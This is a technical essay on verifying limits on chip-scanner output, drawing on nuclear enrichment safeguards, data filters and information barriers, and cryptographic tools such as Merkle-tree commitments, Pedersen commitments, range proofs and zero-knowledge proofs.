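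The data go to European Commission servers in dedicated rooms at the plant, with no connection to the outside world. A data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, stops anything on the inspectors' side from reaching Orano's controls. The diode does not filter content, so it would carry trade secrets out of a plant as readily as weight measurements.

Software called Inspector Studio then analyses the data. It checks that the masses balance and calculates the enrichment of each product or tails cylinder from the enrichment reported for the other stream. If feed $F$, product $P$ and tails $T$ have uranium-235 shares of $x_F$, $x_P$ and $x_T$, then

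$$x_P = \frac{F x_F - T x_T}{P}$$

Garner and Whitaker's imaginary plant used 9,258 tonnes of feed at 0.711 percent and produced 7,706 tonnes of tails at 0.25 percent. The remaining 1,552 tonnes of product must therefore be enriched to 3.0 percent. Richir, Lebrun and colleagues (2017) write in *Development and Functionalities of a Software Tool* that the program also plots the ratios between flows to confirm that the plant ran as declared.

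Inspectors lost little by giving up direct access to the signal. They can now check the weight and enrichment of every product and tails cylinder, where previously they measured a random sample. If an operator used an undeclared feed cylinder at a monitored station, the masses would not balance. A record of a cylinder filling at a normal rate is also evidence that it contains uranium hexafluoride and not some other heavy material. Because Orano withheld the direct signal, inspectors cannot see what happens between readings, which are 10 minutes apart. These readings are still far more frequent than the accounts require, since Garner and Whitaker's feed stations needed one only every two hours.

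Vial and colleagues report that the IAEA has used the system since November 2020 and has cut its inspection days at the plant by 60 percent. Orano no longer has to hold cylinders for monthly inspections. Euratom's inspectors visit as much as before, partly to maintain the equipment. Unannounced inspections also continue.

It is a strong engineering precedent but a weaker political one. France already has nuclear weapons, so it has little reason to secretly make weapons material at a civilian plant under inspection. The European Commission was also a convenient host for the servers, and it is hard to think of an equivalent that both the US and Chinese governments would accept.

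### Sending results instead of data

Georges Besse II is an example of on-site analysis, a more general method in which detailed data stay in the plant, inspectors or their software examine them there, and only the conclusions leave. *Using Process Load Cell Information for IAEA Safeguards at Enrichment Plants*, a paper from Oak Ridge and the University of Glasgow, considers the point at which the IAEA takes custody of data on site separately from what it may send elsewhere. The IAEA guide suggests that inspectors could review sensitive process data with plant staff present. This limits what inspectors can copy, but they can still remember what they see.

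An information barrier is a device that takes in a sensitive measurement and displays only an agreed output, such as a green or red light. The idea is best known from nuclear warhead inspections, where a full measurement could reveal the warhead's design.

*Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck et al., 2010) describes a version for enrichment plants. Each day the plant would send the IAEA a coloured status light. Green would mean that the monitoring equipment was working and the data were within normal ranges. Yellow would mean a partial failure that left enough data for a material balance. Orange would mean that inspectors had lost all data on one or two of the three streams, and red would mean that they could no longer verify any of them. The inspection data would follow less often.

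They also point out the drawback that the lights give inspectors no data to show that the equipment has carried out its checks. A broken or rigged device could show green for months. Sending the data less often also means that a single failure leaves more feed cylinders unverified. At the largest plant they modelled, the number would be 40 if the data went out weekly and 173 if it went out monthly.

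### Getting both sides to trust the filter

Each of these methods depends on equipment that controls which data the inspectors see. Damico (2011), in *Louisiana Enrichment Services Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant Authentication Issues*, identified the data filter as a key concern for both sides in a draft inspection plan for an American centrifuge plant. The operator would probably develop the filter, because it would run on the operator's network. The IAEA would then have to trust that the filter delivered all the agreed data. If the IAEA supplied the filter, the operator would have to trust that it delivered nothing beyond that data.

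Damico compares the plan with K-Area Material Storage, an American nuclear material store where the operator's software also extracts data for inspectors. The electronic seals there authenticate and number their own messages, so inspectors can see when one is missing. Numbering can't expose a reading that was false from the start. To address this, Whitaker and Garner (2016) propose giving inspectors their own weight sensor in *Building Confidence in Approaches for Monitoring the Weight of UF6 Cylinders*.

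At Georges Besse II, Orano scans every update to the inspectors' software for malicious code, and the inspectors use unannounced visits to confirm that the data match what is happening in the plant. A treaty between rivals would probably need a more thorough joint inspection of the filter, beginning with a written list of every permitted input and output. Experts from both sides would read the source code, and each side would compile it on its own computers and confirm that the resulting programs were identical.

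The hardware needs similar treatment, because a rigged chip can defeat sound code. The parties could build six identical units, choose one at random to install, and let each side's experts take some of the others apart. If a supplier had rigged all six, the experts would have a good chance of finding out. If it had rigged only one, that unit would have a one-in-six chance of being installed. Both sides would then seal the installed unit and would have to repeat the process after any change.

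Inspectors should also test the filter with data whose correct result they already know. Inspectors at enrichment plants do a simple version of this when they test scales with sealed check weights. The test data should include some violations, because otherwise a device that always shows green would pass. Even with these checks, experts can miss a well-hidden flaw, and they are more likely to miss one in a more complicated device.

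### Building a filter for a scanner

A scanner filter could start with a counter that goes up by one at each wafer pass and never goes down. If the counter shows 5,200,000 at the start of a month and 5,300,000 at the end, the scanner has made 100,000 passes, even if nobody read the counter in between. Infrequent readings therefore miss no passes and only delay the discovery of a violation. This makes a scanner easier to monitor than a cylinder, because infrequent weighings miss the moment when a cylinder is full.

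Frequent wafer counts could reveal the exposure dose. Suppose a scanner spends 5.6 seconds per wafer on everything except exposure. A layer that needs 10.8 seconds of light then runs at about 220 wafers an hour, while a layer that needs a third more dose takes 14.4 seconds of light and runs at 180. Someone reading hourly counts could tell the two layers apart whenever the scanner ran without a break. A daily count of 3,333, the average in the running example, mixes different layers with idle time and reveals much less about the dose. But a daily count could still reveal the dose if the scanner printed one layer all day, so even daily counts for single machines should stay inside the plant.

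The event filter produces that count. It would receive a message when the scanner loads a wafer, when it first exposes a field, and when it unloads the wafer. Each message would carry a serial number and the date but no exact time, because the time between messages would again give clues about the dose. The filter would count three messages in the right order as one pass. If the scanner loaded 3,350 wafers in a day and rejected 17 before exposure, the filter would report 3,333 passes. An exposure with no wafer loaded, or a gap in the serial numbers, would trigger a warning.

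The daily counts would then pass through a data diode to the inspectorate's computer in a sealed room at the factory. The computer would add up the scanners' counts and send out one monthly total for the plant, such as the 1.68 million passes in the earlier example. Inspectors could look at the daily counts when they visited, with foundry staff in the room.

An information barrier suits questions that require more sensitive data. To confirm that the average exposure lies between 5 and 20 seconds, a device has to read the exposure times, so it should be separate from the pass counter and able to output only yes or no. During a production halt, a barrier could report each day whether the scanner had exposed any product wafers. Permitted passes would need a maintenance label, and because the factory applies the label, inspectors would need another way to check it.

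| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who certifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower readings | The scanner's pass counter | One reading a day | Scanner maker and inspectorate, who confirm that the counter can't run backwards |
| Event filter | Load, exposure and unload messages | One pass count a day, plus warnings | Foundry, scanner maker and inspectorate, after a joint review of the code |
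| On-site analysis | Daily counts from every scanner | A monthly total for the plant | Inspectorate for the calculation, foundry for what leaves the site |
| Information barrier | Exposure times or maintenance labels | Yes or no | Experts from the rival states, because nobody outside sees the inputs |

The foundry should be able to read every outgoing message but not change it. A rigged filter could leak a process setting by hiding it in the last digits of a count, reporting 3,347 instead of 3,333. The foundry would notice the difference by checking its own records. If the foundry blocked the message, the inspectorate would notice the missing serial number, and the two sides could examine the device together.

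### Where the comparison breaks down

A load cell measures only weight, so if its filter fails, inspectors get more weights than they should and the operator loses some of its protection. A scanner's log, however, holds dose, overlay and other process data, so a similar failure could reveal the settings for an entire layer. The safest filter never receives those fields, which means the scanner itself must send only the three permitted messages. But this shifts much of the trust to ASML, whose software would generate those messages.

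At Georges Besse II, the designers collected the weights close to the sensors, and Vial and colleagues report that protecting those connections against cyberattack took considerable effort and money. They conclude that other plants could take the data from the central control system instead. In a chip factory, however, the central system is a worse place to connect because it is likely to combine process settings with customers' orders. Connecting at each scanner would cost more but expose less data.

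The larger difference is that wafer passes, unlike uranium, obey no conservation law. Uranium that leaves a feed cylinder has to end up somewhere, so a false weight at one station tends to create a contradiction at another. A filter could drop 5 percent of a scanner's passes without creating such a contradiction, because the number of passes per finished wafer varies anyway. Inspectors at a chip factory would therefore depend more on the filter than inspectors in France do, and would need to test it more often.

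Updates to scanner software could alter the messages that the filter reads. Snow and colleagues kept the limits for each station separate from the code that applied them, so that the same code could serve different plants. A scanner filter could likewise keep a short table of rules for each scanner model separate from its code, and the parties would usually have to recertify only the table after an update. The IAEA guide warns that adding authentication to finished commercial equipment can be difficult and expensive. ASML could include the three messages in a new model more easily than it could add them to machines already in use, but a treaty would have to cover the older machines as well.

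## Committing to the full log without revealing it

A filter keeps the detailed scanner log inside the factory, where the foundry could edit it. If inspectors asked in June about a lot from 3 May, they couldn't tell whether the record they saw was the original. A commitment solves this problem. The foundry hands over a short value that is calculated from the log but reveals nothing about it. If the log were changed later, it would no longer match that value.

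### Hashes and random values

Commitments usually rely on a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a US standard, produces 256-bit (32-byte) hashes. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of the file gives a completely different one. Finding a file that matches a given hash, or two files with the same hash (a collision), should be practically impossible. Finding a SHA-256 collision by trial and error would take about $2^{128}$ attempts, which would take a computer making a trillion attempts a second about $10^{19}$ years.

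A hash alone doesn't hide a small number. Suppose the foundry publishes the hash of a scanner's monthly pass count, and everyone knows that the count is below 200,000. A competitor can hash every number from 0 to 199,999 and look for the match, which takes a laptop less than a second. The foundry therefore has to mix in a long random value. If $m$ is the record, $r$ the random value and $H$ the hash function, the commitment is

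$$C = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

where $\|$ means joining the two end to end. With a secret $r$ of 256 bits, guessing is hopeless. To open the commitment, the foundry reveals $m$ and $r$, and the inspector recalculates $C$.

To protect the foundry, a commitment must be hiding, which means that nobody can work out $m$ from $C$. To protect the inspectorate, it must also be binding, which means that the foundry can't later open $C$ to a different record. Each record needs its own random value, because otherwise identical records would have identical commitments and a reader could tell that the records matched.

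### One value for 4,000 lots

A Merkle tree lets the foundry commit to a whole month's log and later prove something about one lot without revealing the rest of the log or how many lots the scanner processed. If the foundry committed to the log as a single file, it would have to reveal the entire file to prove anything about one lot. If it made 4,000 separate commitments instead, anyone could count them to learn the number of lots.

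The foundry commits to each lot separately, and these commitments are the leaves of the tree. It joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until one hash, the root, remains. It hands over only the root. Each level doubles the number of leaves, so a tree with 12 levels has room for $2^{12} = 4{,}096$, enough for the 4,000 lots in the running example with 96 leaves left empty.

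To prove that the log included a particular lot, the foundry reveals the lot's record, its random value and 12 hashes, one from each level. The inspector recalculates the leaf, joins it to the first of the 12 hashes and hashes the pair, then joins the result to the second hash and hashes again, and so on. After 12 steps the result should equal the root. At 32 bytes each, the 12 hashes total 384 bytes. They reveal nothing about the other lots, and a scanner with twice as many lots would need only one more hash.

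### Sealed lists of tanks and warheads

Arms control researchers proposed similar methods decades ago. Garwin (1990), in *Verification of Limits on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE)*, suggested that each battalion produce a daily encrypted list of its tanks and other equipment, with a copy going to the other side. When inspectors chose a battalion, its government would supply the unencrypted list and the key. The inspectors would then encrypt the list and check that the result matched the copy they already held.

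Garwin also described deleting every other character of the encrypted text, so that nobody could recover the list even with the key. The remaining text could only be used to check a list that the owner chose to reveal, so it effectively works as a commitment. About 60,000 items would have required 6 megabytes a day, roughly half the capacity of a slow data link at the time, whereas a Merkle root for the same list would be 32 bytes.

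The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) applied the idea to warheads. States won't exchange detailed records until they trust each other, but exchanging such records is one way to build trust. Each state could instead hand over a separate hash for every warhead record and later reveal selected records for inspectors to compare with real weapons. The study noted that the number of hashes would reveal the number of warheads, and suggested hiding it with dummy records, which serve the same purpose as empty leaves in a Merkle tree.

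### The North Korean escrow

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes a more complete scheme, designed for talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States wanted a full declaration of sites and weapons early in the talks. North Korea had reason to refuse, because the declaration would give the United States a list of targets if the talks collapsed. Under the scheme, North Korea would write the full declaration at the start but hand over only the root of a Merkle tree, a value short enough to fit on a piece of paper. It would then reveal the entries for one site at a time as the talks progressed.

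The tree is organized by location. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over the country from 37.5 to 43.5 degrees north and from 124 to 131 degrees east, with points one minute of latitude or longitude apart, or roughly a mile. The grid has $7 \times 6 \times 60^2 = 151{,}200$ points. Joining a point's two coordinates in binary gives an 18-bit key. Each bit chooses one of two branches on the route from the root to the point's leaf, so every location has exactly one possible leaf.

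North Korea would probably declare only 100 to 200 sites, so nearly all the leaves would be empty. An empty leaf still holds a commitment to the statement that no site exists there, and from outside it looks like any other leaf. In an ordinary tree, a state can prove that it declared a site, but to prove that it didn't declare one, it has to open everything. In the map tree, it has to open only one leaf. The United States could name the coordinates of a suspicious building, and North Korea could open the leaf for that location. If the leaf listed a site, the parties would plan an inspection for later. If it was empty, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden was happening there, so leaving out a real site would be risky.

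Each leaf also has an outer and an inner message. The outer message contains the facility's type, coordinates and status, and the hash of the inner message. The inner message lists the warheads, missiles and nuclear material at the site. North Korea could open the outer message early in the talks and the inner one just before an inspection, and it couldn't change the declared inventory in between. The inner message needs its own random value, because a warhead count is as easy to guess as a wafer count.

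The outer message contains a random number that North Korea chooses to hide the contents. It also contains a random number from the inspectors, called a freshness value, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving that value. Inspectors also know when they received the root, so they can place the commitment between two dates. But the freshness value dates only the hash, and the hashed declaration could still be years out of date.

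The mathematics would work equally well for a chip factory, although North Korea wants to hide where its sites are, while a large chip factory's location is public and its secrets are in its records. The North Korean process is also supposed to end with full disclosure. A foundry would expect most of its log to stay sealed permanently, so it has a greater need to be able to open part of a record.

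### What a leaf would hold for a scanner

Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, provide a closer model. They propose a "warhead passport" for the United States and Russia, in which every movement or repair of a warhead adds a record with 11 fields, such as location, status and the work done. Each field has its own random value and hash, and a small Merkle tree joins the fields of each record. Russia could then ask where a warhead was at the time of a record without learning which crew handled it. The system's developers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

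A scanner could have a record for each lot, with eight fields.

| Field | Open to inspectors? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute slot in which the lot started | Yes | Inspectors can compare it with other evidence of activity |
| Wafer passes | Yes | The treaty counts them |
| Pass counter after the last wafer | Yes | It ties the record to the machine |
| Purpose (product, test or maintenance) | Yes | It matters during a production halt |
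| Exact times | No | They reveal the pace of exposure |
| Dose | No | Process secret |
| Overlay | No | Process secret |
| Customer and layer | No | The customer shares the secret |

Eight fields add three levels to the tree. If the foundry puts the four open fields in one half of the small tree and the four sealed fields in the other, it can reveal the open fields by supplying a single hash for the sealed half. With the 12 hashes that connect the lot to the root, the proof needs 13 hashes, or 416 bytes. Opening only the pass count would take 15 hashes, or 480 bytes.

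Opened fields can still reveal what sealed ones contain. Perry and Zhukov give the example of an opened record that shows where a crew removed a component from a warhead. Since the crew didn't transport the warhead, the previous, sealed record must have the same location. For a scanner, exact times create this risk. If two lots of 25 wafers started 410 seconds apart on a scanner that ran without a break, a reader could work out the time per wafer and estimate the dose from it, as with hourly wafer counts.

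A five-minute slot is much too coarse for that calculation if it uses only two lots, but not if it uses a long series. If inspectors opened every slot from a day when the scanner printed only one layer, they could work out its average pace quite accurately. The treaty should therefore limit how many neighbouring slots inspectors may open.

Including dose and overlay in the tree makes the record harder to fake, even if inspectors will never see them, because the times, doses and counts have to fit together. In a serious dispute, a neutral expert could check whether they do. But once the foundry has committed to its dose settings, a government could pressure it to open them. The parties could reasonably leave both fields out, and the scheme would still protect the pass counts.

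The random values also need protection. Eight fields for each of 4,000 lots require 32,000 random values a month. Perry and Zhukov avoid storing them by calculating them from a single secret key, with a function whose results look random to anyone who doesn't have the key. But anyone who stole the key could recalculate every random value and then guess the sealed fields. If the log records dose to the nearest tenth of a millijoule per square centimetre, and the dose lies between 10 and 100, the thief would have only about 900 possibilities to try. Changing the key each month would limit the damage.

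### Handing over a root every day

If the foundry submitted one root a month, it would have up to a month to alter its log before committing to it. Perry and Zhukov's system sends a commitment after every event, which leaves almost no time for editing. But for a scanner, a commitment after every lot would reveal to the inspectorate how busy the machine was from hour to hour. A daily root is a sensible compromise.

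The daily tree could assign leaves by time, as the North Korean tree assigns them by map location. A day has 288 five-minute slots, which fit into a tree with nine levels and 512 leaves. A full lot takes almost seven minutes even at top speed, so more than one lot would rarely start in the same slot, and a longer leaf could cover the exceptions. The foundry would fill every unused leaf with an empty commitment, so the tree would be the same size on busy and quiet days.

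Suppose a power meter shows that the scanner was under heavy load at 3:20 a.m. Inspectors could ask the foundry to open the few slots before that time. If those slots were all empty, the foundry would have to explain what the machine was doing.

Each morning the inspectorate would send a freshness value, and each evening the foundry would return a root. The freshness value is less important than in the North Korean case, because the inspectorate already expects a new root every day, but it stops the foundry from preparing roots in advance. The foundry should also include the previous day's result in each new one, a technique called chaining. If $T_d$ is the root of the tree for day $d$ and $n_d$ is the inspectorate's freshness value, the foundry hands over

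$$R_d = H(R_{d-1} \,\|\, T_d \,\|\, n_d)$$

Changing a record from 3 May would change $T_d$ for that day and every later value of $R$. An inspectorate that had kept all the old roots would notice the change even without chaining, but chaining lets it check the whole history with only the latest value. If several governments receive the roots, they can confirm that they all hold the same history by comparing one 32-byte value. A corrupt official who replaced an old root would also have to replace every later one in every government's files.

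Perry and Zhukov instead chain the records of each warhead and hide the links inside the commitments, so that an outsider can't tell which records belong together until the owner opens the links. A foundry could do the same for each wafer lot. Once it opened the links for a lot, inspectors could follow that lot from scanner to scanner and check that it didn't leave the factory half-finished. They would also learn how many passes the process needs, so this option would suit an investigation better than routine checks.

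Real logs contain honest mistakes, and the foundry could not edit a chained log to correct them without being detected. It would have to add a new record that refers to the old one and explains the error. Warhead passports have a similar field for exceptions, such as a blizzard that delays a train beyond the permitted travel time. The foundry could use the same procedure for overlay results, because it often measures overlay after the wafer leaves the scanner and some results would miss the evening deadline.

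Committing to the log takes little computing time. Perry and Zhukov's test program took 157 milliseconds to commit to one record on an ordinary rented computer. A plant that performs 1.68 million passes a month processes about 2,240 lots a day, counting a lot again each time it returns to a scanner, so the same program would need about six minutes a day.

A daily root still gives the foundry several hours to edit a record. The scanner could remove most of that time by hashing each record immediately after writing it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey, describes a comparable proposal for AI training, in which software built into the chips would save snapshots of a model, hash them, and store the hashes or send them to a server the verifier trusts. Hashing on the scanner would rely on ASML's software, as the event filter already does.

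### Why rivals may want two hash functions

The parties have to agree on a hash function, and each may suspect that the other's national standard has a hidden weakness. A foundry that knew how to find collisions could prepare two versions of a lot record, one with 25 wafers and one with 15, and open whichever suited it. Perry and Zhukov respond to this suspicion by using the American SHA-256 and a Russian standard, GOST R 34.11-94, together. They hash every record with both functions and join the results:

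$$H(x) = H_{\text{US}}(x) \,\|\, H_{\text{RU}}(x)$$

A simple hash combiner concatenates the outputs of two hash functions. To cheat, a foundry would need two records that collide under both functions, so the commitment remains binding if either function is collision-resistant. Combined hashes are twice as long, so the 12-hash proof grows from 384 to 768 bytes. A treaty that included China could pair SHA-256 with the Chinese standard, SM3.

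Joining the results does less to keep the record hidden. Both halves are visible, so a function rigged to leak part of its input would expose that part of the record even if the other function was perfect. This is a greater risk to the foundry than to the inspectorate. Philippe and colleagues point to more elaborate combiners that preserve each required property as long as one of the functions has it, and a scanner treaty should probably use one of those.

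Even a widely trusted hash function can become insecure over time. The National Research Council's 2005 study used SHA-1 as its example of a secure choice, but Philippe and colleagues note that researchers have since produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. A new collision method doesn't automatically undermine old commitments, because a cheat would have to match a hash that is already fixed, which is harder than finding any two files that collide. If a function came into doubt, the foundry could commit to the same records again with a stronger combination.

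Such doubts became more topical on 5 December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the US government had not said which methods were affected. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers from official advice that the problem probably lies in 256-bit elliptic curves, which many digital signatures rely on. The part of that advice quoted in *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) tells organisations to check their key exchange, signatures and certificates, and doesn't mention hash functions.

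Hash commitments don't use elliptic curves, so they would remain secure if Valsorda is right. But the foundry would also need to sign each root so that it couldn't later deny having sent it. Those signatures should use the newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, which OpenAI and Anthropic say their findings do not affect.

### A fixed record can still be false

A commitment fixes what the foundry wrote down, whether or not it was true. If the foundry left 400 of the scanner's 4,000 lots out of the log before committing to it, every lot it did record would still match the root. Lots from an undeclared scanner would not appear in any tree. Philippe and colleagues therefore rely on inspections to establish that a declaration is correct and complete. Inspectors at a chip factory would also need evidence from outside the log, and opening more records would raise their chance of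 catching a false one.

Perry and Zhukov argue that warhead records are likely to be honest because the United States and Russia depend on their own inventory databases, and a state that kept a false second set could lose track of a real weapon. The argument is weaker for a foundry. It needs an accurate log to run its factory, but it could write a program that copies the log, removes every tenth lot from the copy and commits to the result. The factory would still run on the original log, so errors in the copy wouldn't spoil any wafers.

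The foundry could also refuse to open a record or claim to have lost the log. Nobody can reconstruct a record from its hash, so the treaty would have to treat a failure to open as a failed inspection, and someone would have to keep the full records safe. If the foundry kept a false copy of the log, the daily root would at least force it to choose which lots to leave out by each evening, before it knew which slots the inspectors would ask about or what their power meters had recorded.

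## Proving totals and limits from hidden records

To prove a monthly total from its committed log, the foundry would have to open the pass count in all 4,000 lot records, because adding two hashes gives a meaningless number. Another kind of commitment lets inspectors add up numbers they can't see, which is enough for most of the checks a production cap requires. For more complicated rules, the foundry can use a general zero-knowledge proof, which takes far more computing.

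### Adding up sealed numbers

A Pedersen commitment to a number $m$ has the form

$$C = g^m h^r$$

where $r$ is a random value and $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a mathematical group, usually points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can raise $g$ to a power. Working back from the result to the power, which mathematicians call the discrete logarithm problem, should be practically impossible.

Suppose a scanner processes three lots of 25, 24 and 25 wafers, and the foundry commits to each count separately. Multiplying the commitments adds the exponents:

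$$C_1 C_2 C_3 = g^{25+24+25}\, h^{r_1+r_2+r_3} = g^{74}\, h^{r_1+r_2+r_3}$$

The foundry reveals 74 and the sum of the three random values. The inspectors multiply the commitments and check that the result matches these two numbers. They learn the total but not how it divides among the lots.

For a real scanner, the foundry could send one such commitment for each of the 512 leaves in its daily tree, committing to zero for every empty slot. At 32 bytes each, the commitments would take up 16 kilobytes a day. Like the tree's empty leaves, the zeros hide how many lots the scanner handled. At the end of the month, the inspectors would multiply all the commitments together, and the foundry would open the product to reveal the total, 100,000.

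*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026), which uses the same method for limits on payments, describes these commitments as perfectly hiding but only computationally binding. For any count there is some $r$ that would have produced the same $C$, so even unlimited computing power couldn't recover the count. But anyone who could calculate discrete logarithms, or who knew the power $x$ for which $h = g^x$, could open $C$ to any number. Neither side should choose $g$ and $h$ on its own, and the usual solution is to derive them from the hash of a public phrase.

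### Why the entries need a range proof

A foundry could cheat this scheme with a negative entry. Say the scanner processes two lots of 25 wafers, and the foundry commits to the entries 25, 25 and −20. The total opens as 30, although the scanner made 50 passes. Inspectors who ask to see either of the real lots will find it correct, and would discover the fraud only if they asked to see the invented third entry. The arithmetic allows this because the exponents wrap around at a very large number $q$, so −20 is the same as $q - 20$.

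The foundry therefore has to add a range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies between two limits. In Bulletproofs, a common method described in *A Survey on Zero Knowledge Range Proofs and Applications* (2019), the prover commits to a list of the number's binary digits and to a second list with one subtracted from each digit. If every digit is 0 or 1, multiplying each digit by its partner in the second list gives zero. The prover shows that this holds and that the digits form the committed number, without revealing any of them. Eight binary digits cover 0 to 255, which is more than enough for a lot of 25 but excludes $q - 20$.

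Such proofs are small. For a 64-bit number, *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* reports a proof of 672 bytes that takes 3.9 milliseconds to check, or about half a millisecond when the checker handles many at once. One proof can also cover many numbers and grow only slightly. By the same formula, a single proof for all 512 of a scanner's daily entries would take just over a kilobyte.

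With a range proof, the foundry also doesn't have to open the total. If the cap is 120,000 passes, inspectors can divide $g^{120{,}000}$ by the commitment to the total to get a commitment to the difference. The foundry then proves that the difference isn't negative, which lets inspectors check a yes-or-no declaration against the log. The foundry could prove in the same way that its total lies within a declared band.

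The foundry can use the same method to prove limits on its average exposure time without doing division. To show that the average is between 5 and 20 seconds, it commits to its total exposure time $E$ in seconds and its total passes $P$, and proves that $E - 5P$ and $20P - E$ are both at least zero. In the running example, $E$ is 1,080,000 and $P$ is 100,000, so the two results are 580,000 and 920,000. An earlier design needed a separate information barrier to check the average, but here the foundry can prove it with a few multiplications, provided that the exposure times in the log are true.

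Dividing one commitment by another can also be used to check times. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) uses this to let a writer prove that a text grew gradually. The writer commits to the time of each checkpoint, and a range proof on the gap between neighbouring checkpoints shows that they are in order and plausibly spaced. A foundry could prove that lots on a declared scanner started at least five minutes apart, since a full lot takes almost seven minutes at top speed. That would make it harder to pass off an undeclared scanner's output as a declared one's, because the declared scanner would soon appear to print faster than it can.

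### Rules that need a circuit

Sums and differences can't express every rule. The foundry needs a general zero-knowledge proof if it also wants to prove that no serial number appears twice, or that a hidden record belongs under a root it handed over in May.

Programmers first rewrite the rule as a circuit, a long list of small equations called constraints. For example, the equation $b(b-1) = 0$ forces $b$ to be 0 or 1. The foundry fills in values from its log and proves that it knows values that satisfy every equation and match the public information, such as the root and the cap. A type of proof called a zk-SNARK stays short no matter how many equations there are.

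Proving that the total is below the cap requires only a simple circuit that adds the 4,000 pass counts and compares the sum with the cap. Checking that the lots are in time order takes one comparison for each pair of neighbouring lots.

A foundry under a cap has no reason to count a lot twice, because that would only raise its total. But if a treaty tracks output by requiring the foundry to trace finished wafers back to recorded lots, the foundry could use one lot to account for two batches, one of them made on a hidden scanner. *Proof of Source of Funds* (Kavousi, Seres and Wang, 2026) prevents the same double counting when people prove that their cryptocurrency came from legitimate sources. Its circuit checks that all the transactions in a proof are different. Comparing every pair is quick for eight transactions, but 4,000 lots make almost 8 million pairs. A foundry could instead sort the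 lots' serial numbers and prove that each is larger than the last, which takes 3,999 comparisons plus a check that the sorted list contains the same lots.

### The warhead prototype

Perry and Zhukov turned a set of treaty rules into circuits for the warhead passports described in the previous section. The commitment for each event comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the new record follows from the previous one under these rules. The other country checks the proof at once and keeps the commitment for later challenges.

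They compiled the rules with retired staff of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency who had worked on the American and Russian inventory databases. Some simple rules require locations to come from an agreed list and time to move forward. Others connect two events. On the American side, a change of custodian must be followed by an inventory, and a transfer of custody needs two different people. Each journey has a minimum and maximum duration.

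Each country's circuits contain about 23.3 million constraints. On a rented Amazon server with 64 gigabytes of memory, filling in the circuit took an average of 4 minutes and 25 seconds, and generating the proof took another 32 minutes and 50 seconds. The proof was 384 bytes, and the other side could check it in under 25 milliseconds. These averages come from 151 test cases with invented warhead records, so they are good evidence about computing time but not about how the system would perform on a real military database.

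The exception procedure covers innocent rule violations. If a blizzard delays a Russian warhead train beyond the allowed 72 to 80 hours, Russia can't produce the normal proof. Instead, it marks the record as exceptional, proves only that it is claiming an exception, and reveals the field that explains the delay. The United States then accepts the explanation or refers it to a joint commission.

A foundry would need this exception procedure more often than a nuclear force, because scanners crash partway through a lot of wafers and engineers replace faulty parts, possibly including the pass counter. A dishonest foundry could also claim exceptions to avoid proofs it doesn't want to give. Since every claim is visible, the treaty could have inspectors visit any foundry that exceeds a set number of claims in a month.

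The prototype would need one significant change to verify a production cap, because its proofs compare neighbouring records and don't establish a total. The foundry could add a running monthly total of passes to each record, with a rule that each new total must equal the previous one plus the passes in the current lot. The last record of the month would then be enough to prove that the total was below the cap.

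### Proofs for fifty scanners

A plant with 50 scanners, each processing 4,000 lots a month, would need 200,000 proofs a month. At about 37 minutes each, these would take 7.4 million minutes of computing. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the plant would need about 170 servers like Perry and Zhukov's running continuously. With one proof for every wafer pass, or 5 million a month, it would need about 4,300 servers.

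Even 170 servers would cost little compared with 50 scanners, and the inspectorate could check all 200,000 proofs in under an hour and a half. But a proof for each lot would reveal the plant's hourly activity, just as a commitment for each lot would. One proof covering a whole day or month would be better, and faster methods now make that realistic.

Much of the computation is hashing, because the circuit has to recalculate the commitments. Perry and Zhukov note that proving that one leaf belongs to a Merkle tree takes about 826,000 constraints with SHA-256 but only 4,050 with Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs. Even a less favourable version of Poseidon needs over 110 times fewer constraints than SHA-256. *zkSAS* (2026), which turns rules for sharing radio spectrum into circuits, also found that the hash commitment often takes up most of the proving time. If the warhead proofs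 became 100 times faster, they could run on two servers instead of 170.

But Poseidon is young, and governments might hesitate to rely on it. A May review by one of its designers, *Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026* (Khovratovich, 2026), reported an attack on its successor, Poseidon2, that substantially reduces the safety margin without breaking the recommended settings. Researchers had also won a $32,000 prize for finding two inputs to the original Poseidon whose hashes match in three of the seven parts that must match for a full collision.

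The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, had funded much of this testing. In August one of its researchers announced that it was dropping Poseidon from its plans in favour of an ordinary hash function, according to *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* (Ivezic, 2026). The main reason was speed. Newer proof systems calculate directly with bits, so they can handle ordinary hash functions quickly. That suits a treaty, because the United States and China could keep using SHA-256 and SM3 instead of having to approve an unfamiliar function.

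One of these systems, Flock, can prove 42,100 SHA-256 steps a second on one core of a laptop processor, according to Rothblum, who helped design it. (Each step processes one 64-byte block of data.) A month's tree for one scanner, with eight fields for each lot, needs about 98,000 steps, so one core could prove the hashing in a little over two seconds. *BinarySpartan* (Setty, 2026) reports a system that was 4.2 times faster than Flock at proving a single SHA-256 hash of a two-kilobyte message.

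These figures cover the hashing but not the treaty rules. Flock is also a prototype that its designers don't recommend for real use. A short, fast proof isn't necessarily zero-knowledge, so the parties would have to confirm that the version they adopted keeps the log hidden.

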